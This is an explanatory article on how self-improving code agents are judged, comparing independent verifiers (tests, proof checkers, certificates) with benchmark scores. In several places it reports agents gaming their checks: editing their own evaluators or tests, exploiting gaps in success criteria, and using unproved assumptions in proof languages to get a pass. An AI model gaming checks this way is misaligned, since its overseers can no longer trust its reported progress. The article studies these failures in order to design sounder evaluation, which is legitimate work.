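# Independent verifiers as feedback for self-improving code agents

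## How self-improving code agents are judged

A self-improving code agent is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. It repeatedly edits a program, which may be its own, and builds on the edits that are kept. An edit can make the program worse as easily as better, so every such system needs a signal that separates good versions from bad ones. In the best-known systems of 2025, that signal was a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of programming tasks that the agent solves. The alternative is a verifier, a procedure that judges a single proposed version, preferably without any influence from the agent.

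### The loop

Suppose an engineer has a routine that sorts lists of numbers and asks an agent to make it faster. The version in use is called the incumbent. The agent reads the code, perhaps notices that it copies the list unnecessarily often, and writes a new version, called the candidate. A separate program runs the candidate on some lists, checks the output and times it. If the candidate does well, it replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the system discards it, usually keeping a record of the failure for the agent to consult next time. The agent then proposes another edit, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

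Judging the candidate requires a specification, which states what a correct program must do. The specification for sorting is unusually short. The output must contain exactly the elements of the input, including repeats, in non-decreasing order. Speed has no right answer to check against, so it has to be measured, and the result depends on the lists and the machine.

The same loop can change three things. The simplest is an ordinary program, such as the sorting routine. According to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers automatically, Google's production infrastructure now uses scheduling heuristics found by AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. The loop can also change the agent's scaffold, which is the code around the model that holds its prompts, memory, tools and control flow, or the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. *Self-Improvements in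 Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as the pair of weights and scaffold, and describes scaffold changes as typically faster to make and easier to undo than retraining. What follows mainly concerns programs and scaffolds.

For a scaffold, Ren and colleagues write the last step of the loop as a gate:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{\Sigma}_{t+1} & \text{if } V(\tilde{\Sigma}_{t+1}) = 1 \\ \Sigma_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

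Here $\Sigma_t$ is the incumbent, $\tilde{\Sigma}_{t+1}$ is the candidate, and $V$ is a verifier that returns 1 for a pass. The examples given for $V$ are unit tests (small programs that run code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one), regression suites and safety checks. The formula does not require the candidate to beat the incumbent, so an edit that changes nothing would pass unless $V$ tests for improvement.

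### From proofs to benchmark scores

The first fully worked-out proposal for a program that rewrites itself included a very strict verifier. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may change any part of its own code once it has proved that the change helps. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine, a utility function (typically the expected reward over its remaining lifetime) and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the resources its actions use, the rewards, and whatever is known about the environment. A search routine then generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. When a proof shows that running a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine runs that rewrite.

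To show that a rewrite is better than "leaving the code as it is", the proof must also show that waiting isn't worth it, because an unmodified machine would go on searching and might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber could therefore claim that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources. Checking the proofs is trivial, because the machine builds them only from instructions that cannot add an incorrect theorem, but finding them is hard. The machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or memory. Its characteristic mistake is therefore a false rejection, in which it refuses a good change. In a later essay, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber acknowledged that no practical implementation existed yet.

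*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the self-rewriting but replaced proof with experiment, because nobody can prove that a change will help a realistic agent. A new testing tool, for example, might suit one setup and confuse an agent working in another. An existing version of the agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts coding tasks. The underlying language model stays frozen throughout.

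The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a human-filtered set of real issues from open-source Python repositories that the agent has to resolve by changing the code. To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested each new version on 10 tasks, went on to 60 if it could still edit code, and reserved a 200-task test for the strongest. Over 80 iterations, or about two weeks, the best score on the SWE-bench subset rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the agent's score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the changes behind these gains were mundane, such as editing a file by replacing a string instead of rewriting the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing among them.

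This system archived every version that compiled and could still edit a codebase, even if it scored worse than its parent. A higher score only raised a version's chance of having descendants. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions that scored worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage before it produced the best agent.

Zhang and colleagues tested how far the gains extended beyond the benchmark used in the search. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot reaching 24.5% on SWE-bench, against a baseline of 20.0%. The search therefore produced some general improvement, though a good part of the thirty-point rise on SWE-bench may well depend on having searched on SWE-bench.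 The design also rests on an assumption, stated openly in the paper, that a better score on coding tasks indicates a better ability to improve oneself. This is plausible because rewriting an agent is a coding task, but the benchmark measures repairs to other people's software and doesn't directly measure the quality of the agent's next self-edit.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a similar system in the same year. Theirs always hands the next edit to the best version so far, where "best" mixes accuracy with economy:

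$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{time}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

A run that hits the time limit loses half its utility. With these weights, cutting the cost of a problem from \$2 to \$1 adds as much utility as raising accuracy by five percentage points, so choosing the weights means judging what counts as better.

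On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to 53% in a run of 15 iterations that cost about \$7,000. The score was 47% at iteration 9, fell to 27% at iteration 13, rose to 53% at iteration 14 and ended at 51%. With so few tasks, it is hard to say how much of such swings came from the edits and how much from luck. In a second experiment, on mathematics and science questions that the underlying reasoning model already answered well, Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement.

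These percentages come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what a current agent would score. The designs have dated less. Ren and colleagues describe two successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses versions by estimating how well their descendants will do, and Live-SWE-agent, which extends its own scaffold while working on an issue. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further by replacing the fixed criterion with evaluators that change along with the agents. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and identified the evaluator as the one bottleneck that recurs in every kind of self-improvement.

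### What a benchmark is made of

It would be easy to conclude that researchers began with a verifier, moved to a benchmark and must now choose between the two. But a coding benchmark already contains verifiers. Write $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for its tasks, $A(t_i)$ for the code that agent $A$ produces on task $i$, and $V_i$ for the check that comes with that task, which is usually a set of unit tests. The benchmark score is

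$$S(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i\big(A(t_i)\big).$$

A self-improving code agent's score is its average result over a set of tasks, each checked by a verifier $V_i$. An error in any $V_i$ directly affects the score. *Veritas* points out that benchmark verifiers do have errors, even after costly expert review.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for evaluators with soundness guarantees, such as proof checkers, and call learned or prompted evaluators "judges". Ren and colleagues use "verifier" more broadly and include test suites, even though a wrong program can pass them. The broader usage fits coding agents better because the evaluator most of them have is a test suite.

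The formula also shows how the verifier's role changed between 2003 and 2025. The Gödel machine's verifier evaluated the rewrite directly, by checking a proof that the new machine was better than the old one. A benchmark's verifiers check code that the new agent wrote for other purposes, and only the average over many of these checks measures the agent itself.

This hardly matters for the sorting routine, because the routine is what the engineer wants and a verifier can examine its output directly. She could still build a small benchmark from a hundred lists, a check on each output and the percentage correct, but a routine that sorts only 97 of the lists is broken. If she instead asks the agent to improve its own scaffold, she has no specification of a correct scaffold to check against, and the percentage becomes informative. For any given loop, it is useful to ask which of the three parts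 it still needs: the tasks, the checks or the overall score.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents ELITE, a system that runs whatever tests are available while it solves a task but does not use the benchmark results of new versions to decide which changes to integrate. The paper compares ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, which do receive such results during the search, from 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Two other sets of 50 tasks are used only after the search, to measure what each system has achieved.

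### Independent in what sense

People who recommend verifiers usually recommend independent ones. "Independent" can mean that the agent did not write the verifier, that the agent cannot change it, or that the two do not make the same mistakes. A verifier can have any of these properties without the others.

The most visible issue is who writes the tests. An engineer might save time by asking the agent that writes a sorting routine to write its tests as well. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats this arrangement as a source of failure in its own right and studies what external boundary is needed to prevent regressions in deployment. But *SpecForge* (2026) concludes that an agent may propose its own feedback signal, provided the signal comes from executing code. Its experiment varied only the signal and held the search procedure, budget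 and model fixed. In one arm, the model scored its code against the specification without running anything.

Running a candidate program determines whether it passes a given test, regardless of the agent's opinion, but not whether the test was the right one to write. If the agent's tests contain only lists without repeated numbers, a routine that loses repeats will pass every time.

An agent that had no part in writing a verifier may still be able to edit it, and can then raise its score by tampering. The Gödel machine is the extreme case because it can rewrite even its own proof searcher, and the only protection is that the rewrite needs a proof first. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, did not let the agent modify their archive or their method of picking parents. In Robeyns and colleagues' system, two of the benchmarks were in the agent's own codebase, which the agent edits.

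Some research systems deliberately change their own evaluators. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) coded 114 studies of self-improvement, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of those 90, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of the 14 report no fixed external reference for checking the changes. The counts are approximate because a language model did the first round of coding, and humans confirmed its codes in 81% of the entries they rechecked.

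Shared error is the hardest of the three to notice. Suppose the engineer gets the tests from a second copy of the same model and locks them in a directory the agent cannot write to, so the agent neither wrote the tests nor can change them. If both copies tend to forget about repeated numbers, the tests will still pass code that makes that mistake. This worry is realistic because in 22% of the 90 studies, the signal that guides development includes the acting system's own judgement.

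The census by Chen and colleagues gives a way to state the damage, for the related case of two graders, one guiding the search and one auditing the result afterwards. Let $b$ be the first grader's systematic bias in favour of a given system, and let $\lambda$ measure how much of that bias the auditor shares. On average, and provided the auditor's remaining errors cancel out, the audit misstates the true gain by

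$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(s_0)\big],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting system and $S_{\text{final}}$ the last one. If the search has pushed the bias up by 8 points and the auditor shares half of it, the audit reports 4 points of improvement that never happened. Fresh tasks do not remove this term, because the fault lies in the grader. Switching to another company's model may not remove it either. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a judge learned to accept wrong answers, and judges from other model families accepted them too.

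Estimating $\lambda$ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable check of the property in question. In this case, the engineer can write one in a few lines of code that count how often each number occurs in the input and in the output and compare the counts. This check catches the missing repeats whichever model wrote the routine.

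## Deciding whether a verifier can replace the benchmark score

The check for missing repeats tests one version of the sorting routine and needs no benchmark tasks. An improvement loop that ran entirely on the results of such checks would avoid many of the problems with benchmark scores. Whether a loop can run this way depends mostly on what the engineer is trying to improve.

### The case for verdicts

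A verifier's verdict applies to a particular candidate. If the new routine drops a repeated number, the verifier can reject it and return the list on which it failed, which gives the agent a specific failure to fix. A benchmark score is much less informative about a single edit. If an agent succeeds half the time on a benchmark of 50 tasks, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, which is more than most small edits would improve it.

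The advantage is much smaller for a scaffold, because the verifier usually examines the code the scaffold writes rather than the scaffold itself.

Verifiers can also work on new inputs for which nobody has prepared an answer. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a classical example. Suppose a program multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$, with entries 0 or 1 and arithmetic modulo 2, and returns $C$. The verifier draws a random vector $v$ and tests whether $A(Bv) = Cv$, which doesn't require knowing the correct product. The test takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, compared with $n^3$ for schoolbook multiplication. A wrong $C$ passes with probability at most 1/2, so ten independent tests reduce that probability to below one in a thousand.

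*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) also has the model generate the tasks. A proposer writes a formal specification, a solver writes a Rust program with a proof that it meets the specification, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. The loop trains the model's weights on the solutions that pass. The resulting model outperformed one trained only on the seed corpus, and it performed better as the number of generated tasks grew.

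Somebody still has to choose the inputs, and the faulty routine would pass if none of the lists contained repeats. *Propose, Solve, Verify* found that the difficulty and diversity of the proposed tasks mattered as well as verification. A generated task can be valid but have little relevance to the work the agent will later be given.

The third attraction is that there is no fixed task list for the agent to memorise, or to saturate by solving everything on it. Memorising is a problem for scaffolds, which many papers call harnesses. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from evolving a scaffold shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks. *TransHarness* (2026) found that gains on the tasks used in the search can become losses on a new benchmark.

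But an agent can also overfit to a verifier that never changes. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) studied agents that write code to control robots and other embodied systems. When such an agent could read the success criteria, it gained extra score from any gap between the criteria and the instruction. The study measured how much of the score came from such gaps by scoring the same instructions under alternative criteria. New inputs don't prevent this, because the gap is the same on every input.

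A benchmark score is an average of verdicts, so moving from scores to verifiers does not remove the faults of benchmarks. *Veritas* notes that three well-known agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and τ-bench, all went through a cycle of release, outside audit and repair. An improvement loop uses its verifier's verdicts unchecked because it has no other way to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

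*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes the case most confidently, arguing that checking often takes far less work than generating and that a proof checker "cannot be flattered". It treats AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two mathematics systems from Google DeepMind, as existence proofs that self-improvement works when the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. The two systems are good evidence for mathematics, where the statement to be proved is already formal, but they don't show how much of software comes with such a statement.

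### The case for scores

A capable coding agent does well across many tasks, most of which nobody has seen yet. A benchmark score gives at least an estimate of this ability, which no single verdict from a verifier can measure. For scaffolds, the score is often the only evidence available.

In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model reads traces of its own runs and proposes limited edits to its scaffold. The system then re-runs the benchmark and keeps only the edits that pass a no-regression rule. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though only under fixed benchmarks, as the paper acknowledges. *Raven* (2026) reports a stronger test, in which a scaffold chosen on training tasks ran on tasks withheld from the search, with the model frozen. The scaffold improved results on all seven benchmarks, by as much as 15.4 percentage points on AppWorld and 13.7 on LiveCodeBench, so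 a search guided by scores can find improvements that don't depend on memorising the training tasks.

A more awkward objection is that the gains may come from extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold evolution with running the original scaffold five times on each task, using three models and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method had the same budget. When no tests were available and the model had to judge its own work, a single run of the original scaffold scored 68.2% on average. Choosing among five runs raised that to 72.3%, while the evolved scaffold scored 67.4%. On GPT-5.4, the evolved scaffold scored nearly six points lower than the original.

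With tests available, five runs of the original scaffold reached 82.0%, while a single run of the evolved scaffold reached 69.7%. This comparison favors repeated sampling, because the tests are used to select the winning attempt on the same task being scored. When the evolved scaffold also gets five attempts and any success counts, it reaches 79.0%, still below the original. An engineer whose users bring new problems without tests cannot select attempts this way, but she could have the model choose among its own attempts, which also beat scaffold evolution.

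Wang and colleagues did find that evolution helped on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unfamiliar rules. Adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated refinement under a fixed scaffold by 80% at the same budget. They attribute this partly to the games' detailed feedback and partly to the room left for improvement.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) turns the objection into a procedure that divides a gain into overfitting to the search tasks, the effect of extra computation, and a remainder, which is the most that might generalise. Across 11 models and three methods of scaffold evolution, that remainder varied widely, and gains on the search tasks often failed to transfer. I take these results as a case against careless scoring, but they give no reason to think a verifier's verdict on one output could have measured the scaffold better.

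### Why a valid patch does not show a better agent

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey covering 108 methods, put the difficulty in a single line. Let $p_t$ be a patch that the agent has written, $e_t$ the environment in which the tests run, and $V$ the verifier. Then

$$V(p_t; e_t) = 1 \quad \text{does not establish} \quad \Delta J_t > 0.$$

The quantity on the right is the expected gain from updating the agent from $\mathcal{A}_t$ to $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$:

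$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(\mathcal{A}_{t+1}, q; B) - s(\mathcal{A}_t, q; B)\big].$$

Here $q$ is a task from $\mathcal{D}$, the range of tasks people will use the agent for, $s$ is the agent's performance on $q$, and $B$ is a budget that both versions share. The verdict is about one piece of software, but the gain depends on everything the agent does afterwards.

Suppose the agent repairs the sorting routine by counting how often each number occurs and writing the numbers out in order. The patch passes, and the agent adds a rule to its own instructions to always sort by counting. This method is excellent for whole numbers in a small range but useless for customer records, so the agent is now worse at a job it used to do well, even though the verifier made no mistake.

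Real systems have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues describe CTIM-Rover, a repair agent given memories from earlier tasks. It did no better than the same agent without them, probably because some of the memories were distracting. In another study they cite, agents adopted permanent rules in 15 of 60 runs because of failures that had never happened. An agent can also make the opposite error and discard a correct diagnosis because the patch containing it failed.

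According to the survey, establishing $\Delta J_t > 0$ requires a comparison with a frozen copy of the agent that gets the same tasks, tools and budget but does not retain the update. It also requires separate tasks for building updates, choosing among them and reporting the result. The survey recommends reporting gains and losses separately. If, out of 100 tasks, the updated agent solves 12 that the old agent failed and fails 8 that the old agent solved, the average gain of four points does not show the eight losses, which matter to anyone who depended on those tasks.

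Verifiers check each task in a benchmark, but they cannot supply the range of tasks or the frozen copy that a properly collected score requires.

### Finding solutions more often, or solving more tasks

Even a properly collected score doesn't show why an agent solves more tasks than before. The agent may be finding solutions it could always have submitted, or it may now be able to submit solutions that the old system ruled out. Lu separates the two by asking which tasks have any acceptable solution under a given checker and set of permissions, regardless of how likely the agent is to find one.

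Lu defines a system's native reach as the set of tasks that have an acceptable solution under the default permissions, and its closure frontier as the larger set that have one under any permissions the system can grant. Better search changes neither set. Making an optional permission the default enlarges the native reach, but only within the existing frontier. To get beyond the old frontier, the new system must either allow a submission that the old one prohibited or accept one that the old one rejected. The proof is elementary, as Lu says, but it makes clear what someone claiming a new capability has to show.

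A repair experiment illustrates the distinction. The programs are small Boolean circuits laid out as a binary tree. With eight inputs, the tree has seven internal nodes, each of which combines the two values below it by AND, OR or XOR. This gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ programs, all of which compute different functions. The agent starts with the program that has AND at every node and must find the one that matches a hidden target on all 256 input combinations.

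Lu compared two search methods. The blind method submits programs to the verifier in a fixed order until one passes. The guided method uses the same order but saves every counterexample, which is an input that a rejected program got wrong, paired with the correct output. It skips any program that fails a saved counterexample. Lu ran both methods on every reachable target under 16 different orderings, with four and eight inputs and with restricted and full permission to edit, for 36,864 paired runs.

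Most of those runs had eight inputs and allowed all edits. In these runs, the blind method needed 1,094 verifier calls on average, which is halfway through the list of 2,187 programs, as expected. The guided method averaged 10.42 calls and never needed more than 35. Narrowing 2,187 programs to one by repeated halving takes about eleven steps, so the guided method's average is consistent with each counterexample eliminating about half of the remaining programs.

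Yet both methods could reach the same 2,187 targets. A true counterexample never eliminates a correct program, so the guided method always arrives at the same answer as the blind one. The count of verifier calls also overstates the saving, because it leaves out the work of inspecting the programs that the guided method skips.

Changing the permissions had the opposite effect. Under the restricted rules, the agent could edit only the four nodes directly above the inputs, which left 81 reachable targets. One unreachable target outputs 1 when the first four inputs are all 1, or the last four are, or both. If the first four inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, the correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into a zero, so the right half of the tree yields 0 whatever operators it contains. The top node is fixed as AND, so the program outputs 0. More searching under the restricted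 rules therefore can't find a solution, but letting the agent edit the top node makes one available.

A wider set of solvable tasks can lower a score. With a budget of 81 calls, the blind method is certain to find any of the 81 targets under the restricted rules. When all edits are permitted, it has many more programs to search, and it finds a given target within 81 calls in only about one of every 27 orderings.

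The experiment uses tiny programs with a complete specification and no language model, so its figures don't show how much work counterexamples would save a coding agent in a real repository. The distinction doesn't depend on those figures. For example, when the Darwin Gödel Machine learned to make several attempts and choose among them, that was probably better search in Lu's sense, but its higher score could not have shown whether it was.

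### Four questions to ask in order

The first question is whether the engineer wants a correct program or a more capable agent. Zhou and colleagues distinguish these goals by whether the improvement persists in the agent. They classify AlphaEvolve's search for better algorithms as ordinary task solving because it improves the programs but leaves the agent unchanged. A verifier may be enough if she wants only the program, but to improve the agent she needs a score over many tasks, and the remaining questions apply to the check on each task.

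The next question is whether she can state in full what counts as correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate when users disagree about the right answer. Suppose two colleagues ask for a sorted list of customer names, and one wants Å filed with A while the other wants it after Z, as in Swedish. The verifier gives each output one verdict, so its verdict on a list sorted either way will be wrong for one of them. The paper also proves that if no output satisfies both readings, a verifier must reject everything to avoid accepting a wrong answer under either one. Asking each colleague once what they meant is enough to resolve the ambiguity.

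Even with a complete specification, checking a solution may take a lot of work, so the third question is whether checking takes much less effort than producing. It often does. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, the model GLM-4.5 used about 75.3 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one. But according to the same paper, some tasks take nearly as much effort to check as to solve, and showing that a program has no security holes can take far more effort than writing it. Lu's circuit checker tests every combination of input values, so a circuit with eight inputs requires 256 cases and one with 64 requires about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

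When a full check is impractical, people usually check a sample, so a pass shows only that the code works on the sampled inputs. In Lu's example, a function looks up an item in a list of three and should return a default value for any position outside the list. A half-finished repair handles positions that are too high but not negative ones. It passes tests at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but a check of all eight positions from −3 to 4 rejects it because it returns the last item in the list at −1.

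Finally, is there also a quantity to improve, such as speed, memory or cost? A correctness verdict cannot rank two correct programs.

| Goal | Full specification? | Cheap check? | Quantity to improve? | What should guide the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct sorting routine | Yes | Yes | None | A verifier alone |
| A correct and faster routine | Yes, for correctness | Yes, but timing needs repeated runs | Running time | A verifier, then measured time among the candidates that pass |
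| A better scaffold | Only for the individual tasks | Often for one task, but not for a whole benchmark | Success across tasks at a fixed budget | A score built from verdicts, with separate tasks for the final report |
| An open-ended request, such as a clearer settings page | No | Rarely | User satisfaction | People's judgement, with verifiers for the parts that have a specification |

In the first case the loop ends when a candidate passes. If the routine must also be fast, the loop has no natural end, and some of the problems with benchmarks return, because an agent can tune the routine to the particular lists the engineer uses to time it.

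For a scaffold, it matters whether a verifier replaces the benchmark score as feedback or as a measurement. ELITE dropped the score from its search, but its developers still needed held-out tasks to measure what it had achieved. I expect most developers will be able to remove the score from the search fairly easily but will still need it at the end to learn whether the agent improved.

The open-ended request is the hardest of the four. A verifier can confirm that the settings page loads and that every button works, but it cannot measure whether people find the page clearer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls users the most faithful verifiers. It extracts training signals from their comments and behaviour, and reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark. Few systems do anything similar. Of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 99 learn from the results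 of running code and only 5 from the judgement of developers.

*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tries to build the missing verifier. It removes one good property from a copy of a response and tests whether a candidate verifier program ranks the original higher. With feedback from the chosen verifier, two sizes of model produced responses that won about 59% and 57% of comparisons with direct generation. Since 50% would mean no difference, the gain is useful but modest. On such tasks, the engineer should still show the page to some of the people who will use it.

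## Choosing the kind of verifier

Verifiers range from programs that check mathematical proofs to language models that evaluate code by reading it. They differ mainly in how many inputs a pass covers and in what else must be true for the pass to be meaningful. They are listed below roughly from the strongest guarantee to the weakest, though a well-built verifier of a weaker kind can be more useful than a poorly built one of a stronger kind.

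### A specification for sorting

Most verifiers need a specification, so the engineer should write one for the sorting routine before choosing. Let $x$ be the input list and $y$ the output. The output is correct if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Ordered}(y):\quad y_i \le y_{i+1}\ \text{ for every neighbouring pair}$$

$$\text{SameItems}(x,y):\quad \text{count}(v,x)=\text{count}(v,y)\ \text{ for every number } v$$

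The first condition is nearly worthless on its own, though it is the one people associate with sorting. A routine passes if it returns an empty list for every input, because an empty list has no neighbouring pair in the wrong order. The second condition alone is no better, because a routine passes if it returns its input unchanged. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for any list of numbers.

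In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the specifications of some of their hardest benchmark tasks this way. They deleted one condition at a time and confirmed that each omission allowed some unintended behaviour.

Another way to test a specification is to give it wrong answers. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) did this for a collection of 1,006 programming-contest problems. After expert review, they converted 85% of the output conditions into runnable checks and ran them on outputs known to be wrong, exposing 60 incomplete specifications. One was for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and it accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

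### Proof checkers

A proof checker is the only kind of verifier whose pass covers every input. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, describe the task as follows. A specification is a pair $\sigma = (P, Q)$, where $P$ says which inputs are allowed and $Q$ relates each input to its correct outputs. The agent supplies a program $\pi$ and a certificate $\kappa$. The verifier accepts if $\kappa$ establishes that, on every input satisfying $P$, the program terminates and returns an output satisfying $Q$. For a sorting routine $f$, the agent has to prove that $f$ always terminates and that

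$$\forall x:\ \text{Ordered}(f(x)) \,\wedge\, \text{SameItems}(x, f(x)).$$

A finite proof can cover infinitely many lists by induction. Suppose the routine sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first number in its proper place. An empty list is already sorted. If the routine correctly sorts every list of length $n$, then given a list of length $n+1$, it correctly sorts all but the first number. Inserting that number in the right place preserves the order and raises that number's count by one, so the routine also sorts every list of length $n+1$ correctly. The proof checker confirms each step.

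In Lean, the agent writes the whole proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. In Dafny, and in Verus, which works on Rust programs, the agent instead annotates the code with statements such as loop invariants, which must hold on every pass through a loop. Each tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove or refute them automatically. This saves the agent a lot of work, but the engineer has to trust the solver. Zhao and colleagues point out that Z3, a widely used solver, is a massive system with a known history of bugs.

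She also has to trust the checker's settings. These languages let a programmer assume a statement without proving it, which is convenient in unfinished work. Zhao and colleagues found models using such features to obtain a pass. Xie and colleagues ran Verus with a setting that forbids these features. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole software projects in Lean, used a grader that accepts only approved axioms. For 14% of the specifications that the strongest agent left unproved, the grader had rejected the agent's attempt as cheating.

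A proof establishes only what the specification requires, and the sorting specification doesn't cover speed. The easiest program to prove correct is often a slow one. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents proved that their own versions met all 250 specifications, but proved only 201 for the original code. Li and colleagues had to tell their agents which algorithm or running time to aim for, because agents could otherwise satisfy some specifications with exponential-time programs.

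A rejection may mean only that the agent could not find a proof, as with the Gödel machine. Li and colleagues give the example of two correct programs that find the largest number in a list. One works down the list recursively, and its proof follows the same steps. The other keeps a running maximum, and its proof needs a stronger statement, true for any starting value, that is not in the specification, so an agent might manage only the first proof.

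If a loop can obtain a checked disproof of a statement about a candidate program, the disproof establishes that the program violates the statement. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates Rust programs into Lean and labels each statement about them with a checked proof or a checked disproof.

### What models can prove now

A proof checker is practical only if the agent can supply proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) generally gave models five attempts per task and reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Many tasks were easy, and the mix of tasks differed between languages. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote matching specifications for the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages, and success rates were much lower.

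| Tasks | Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, Bursuc and colleagues | Several general models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| 77 algorithms, Zhao and colleagues | Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| 77 algorithms, Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 1,006 contest problems, proof only, Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | – | 13.8% | – |
| 77 algorithms, Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 48.1% |
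| 108 library tasks, Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 22.2% |
| 43 software projects, Ye and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 62.8% |

The two Lean results on the 77 algorithms, published about six months apart, suggest rapid progress, but the conditions also changed. Zhao and colleagues allowed GPT-5.3 Codex eight rounds of repair, while Li and colleagues gave each agent Lean tools, up to \$30 and up to three hours per task. Li and colleagues' method has the agent plan the program and the proof together before writing either. The same model with the same tools and budget solved 39.0% without that method, so most of the rise came from something other than the method.

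On Verina, an older set of 189 Lean tasks, the change is even larger. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 completed the proof for 4.9% of tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 77.2% with Li and colleagues' method, though again in a different set-up. All these models already have successors, so the table is more likely to understate than overstate what a current agent can do.

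Proving code correct is still much harder than writing it. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the contest problems but produced valid proofs for only 13.8%. When it had to write the specification, code and proof itself, it succeeded on 6.8%. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a Lean benchmark, warns that strong results on formal mathematics may not carry over to verified code.

In Ye and colleagues' projects, GPT-5.5's median solution had 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof at the 90-minute limit. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects, because the remaining proofs tended to depend on facts about the whole project that it had not discovered. Across the agents tested, specifications requiring an output to account for all the relevant inputs failed most often, 47.1% of the time.

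The SameItems condition is a requirement of that type, but sorting is a short, well-studied problem, and Zhao and colleagues found that models do reasonably well on it. The engineer can therefore expect an agent to prove a sorting routine, at least in Dafny. If her routine is in Python, she would first have to translate it, as Ye and colleagues did for 30 of their projects. The proof would apply to the translation.

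### Certificates for single answers

The engineer may need to know only that a particular answer is correct. In that case, the program can return a certificate with each answer for a small checker to confirm. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6 and adds the equation $6 = 3 \times 18 - 48$. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must also divide $3 \times 18 - 48$, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

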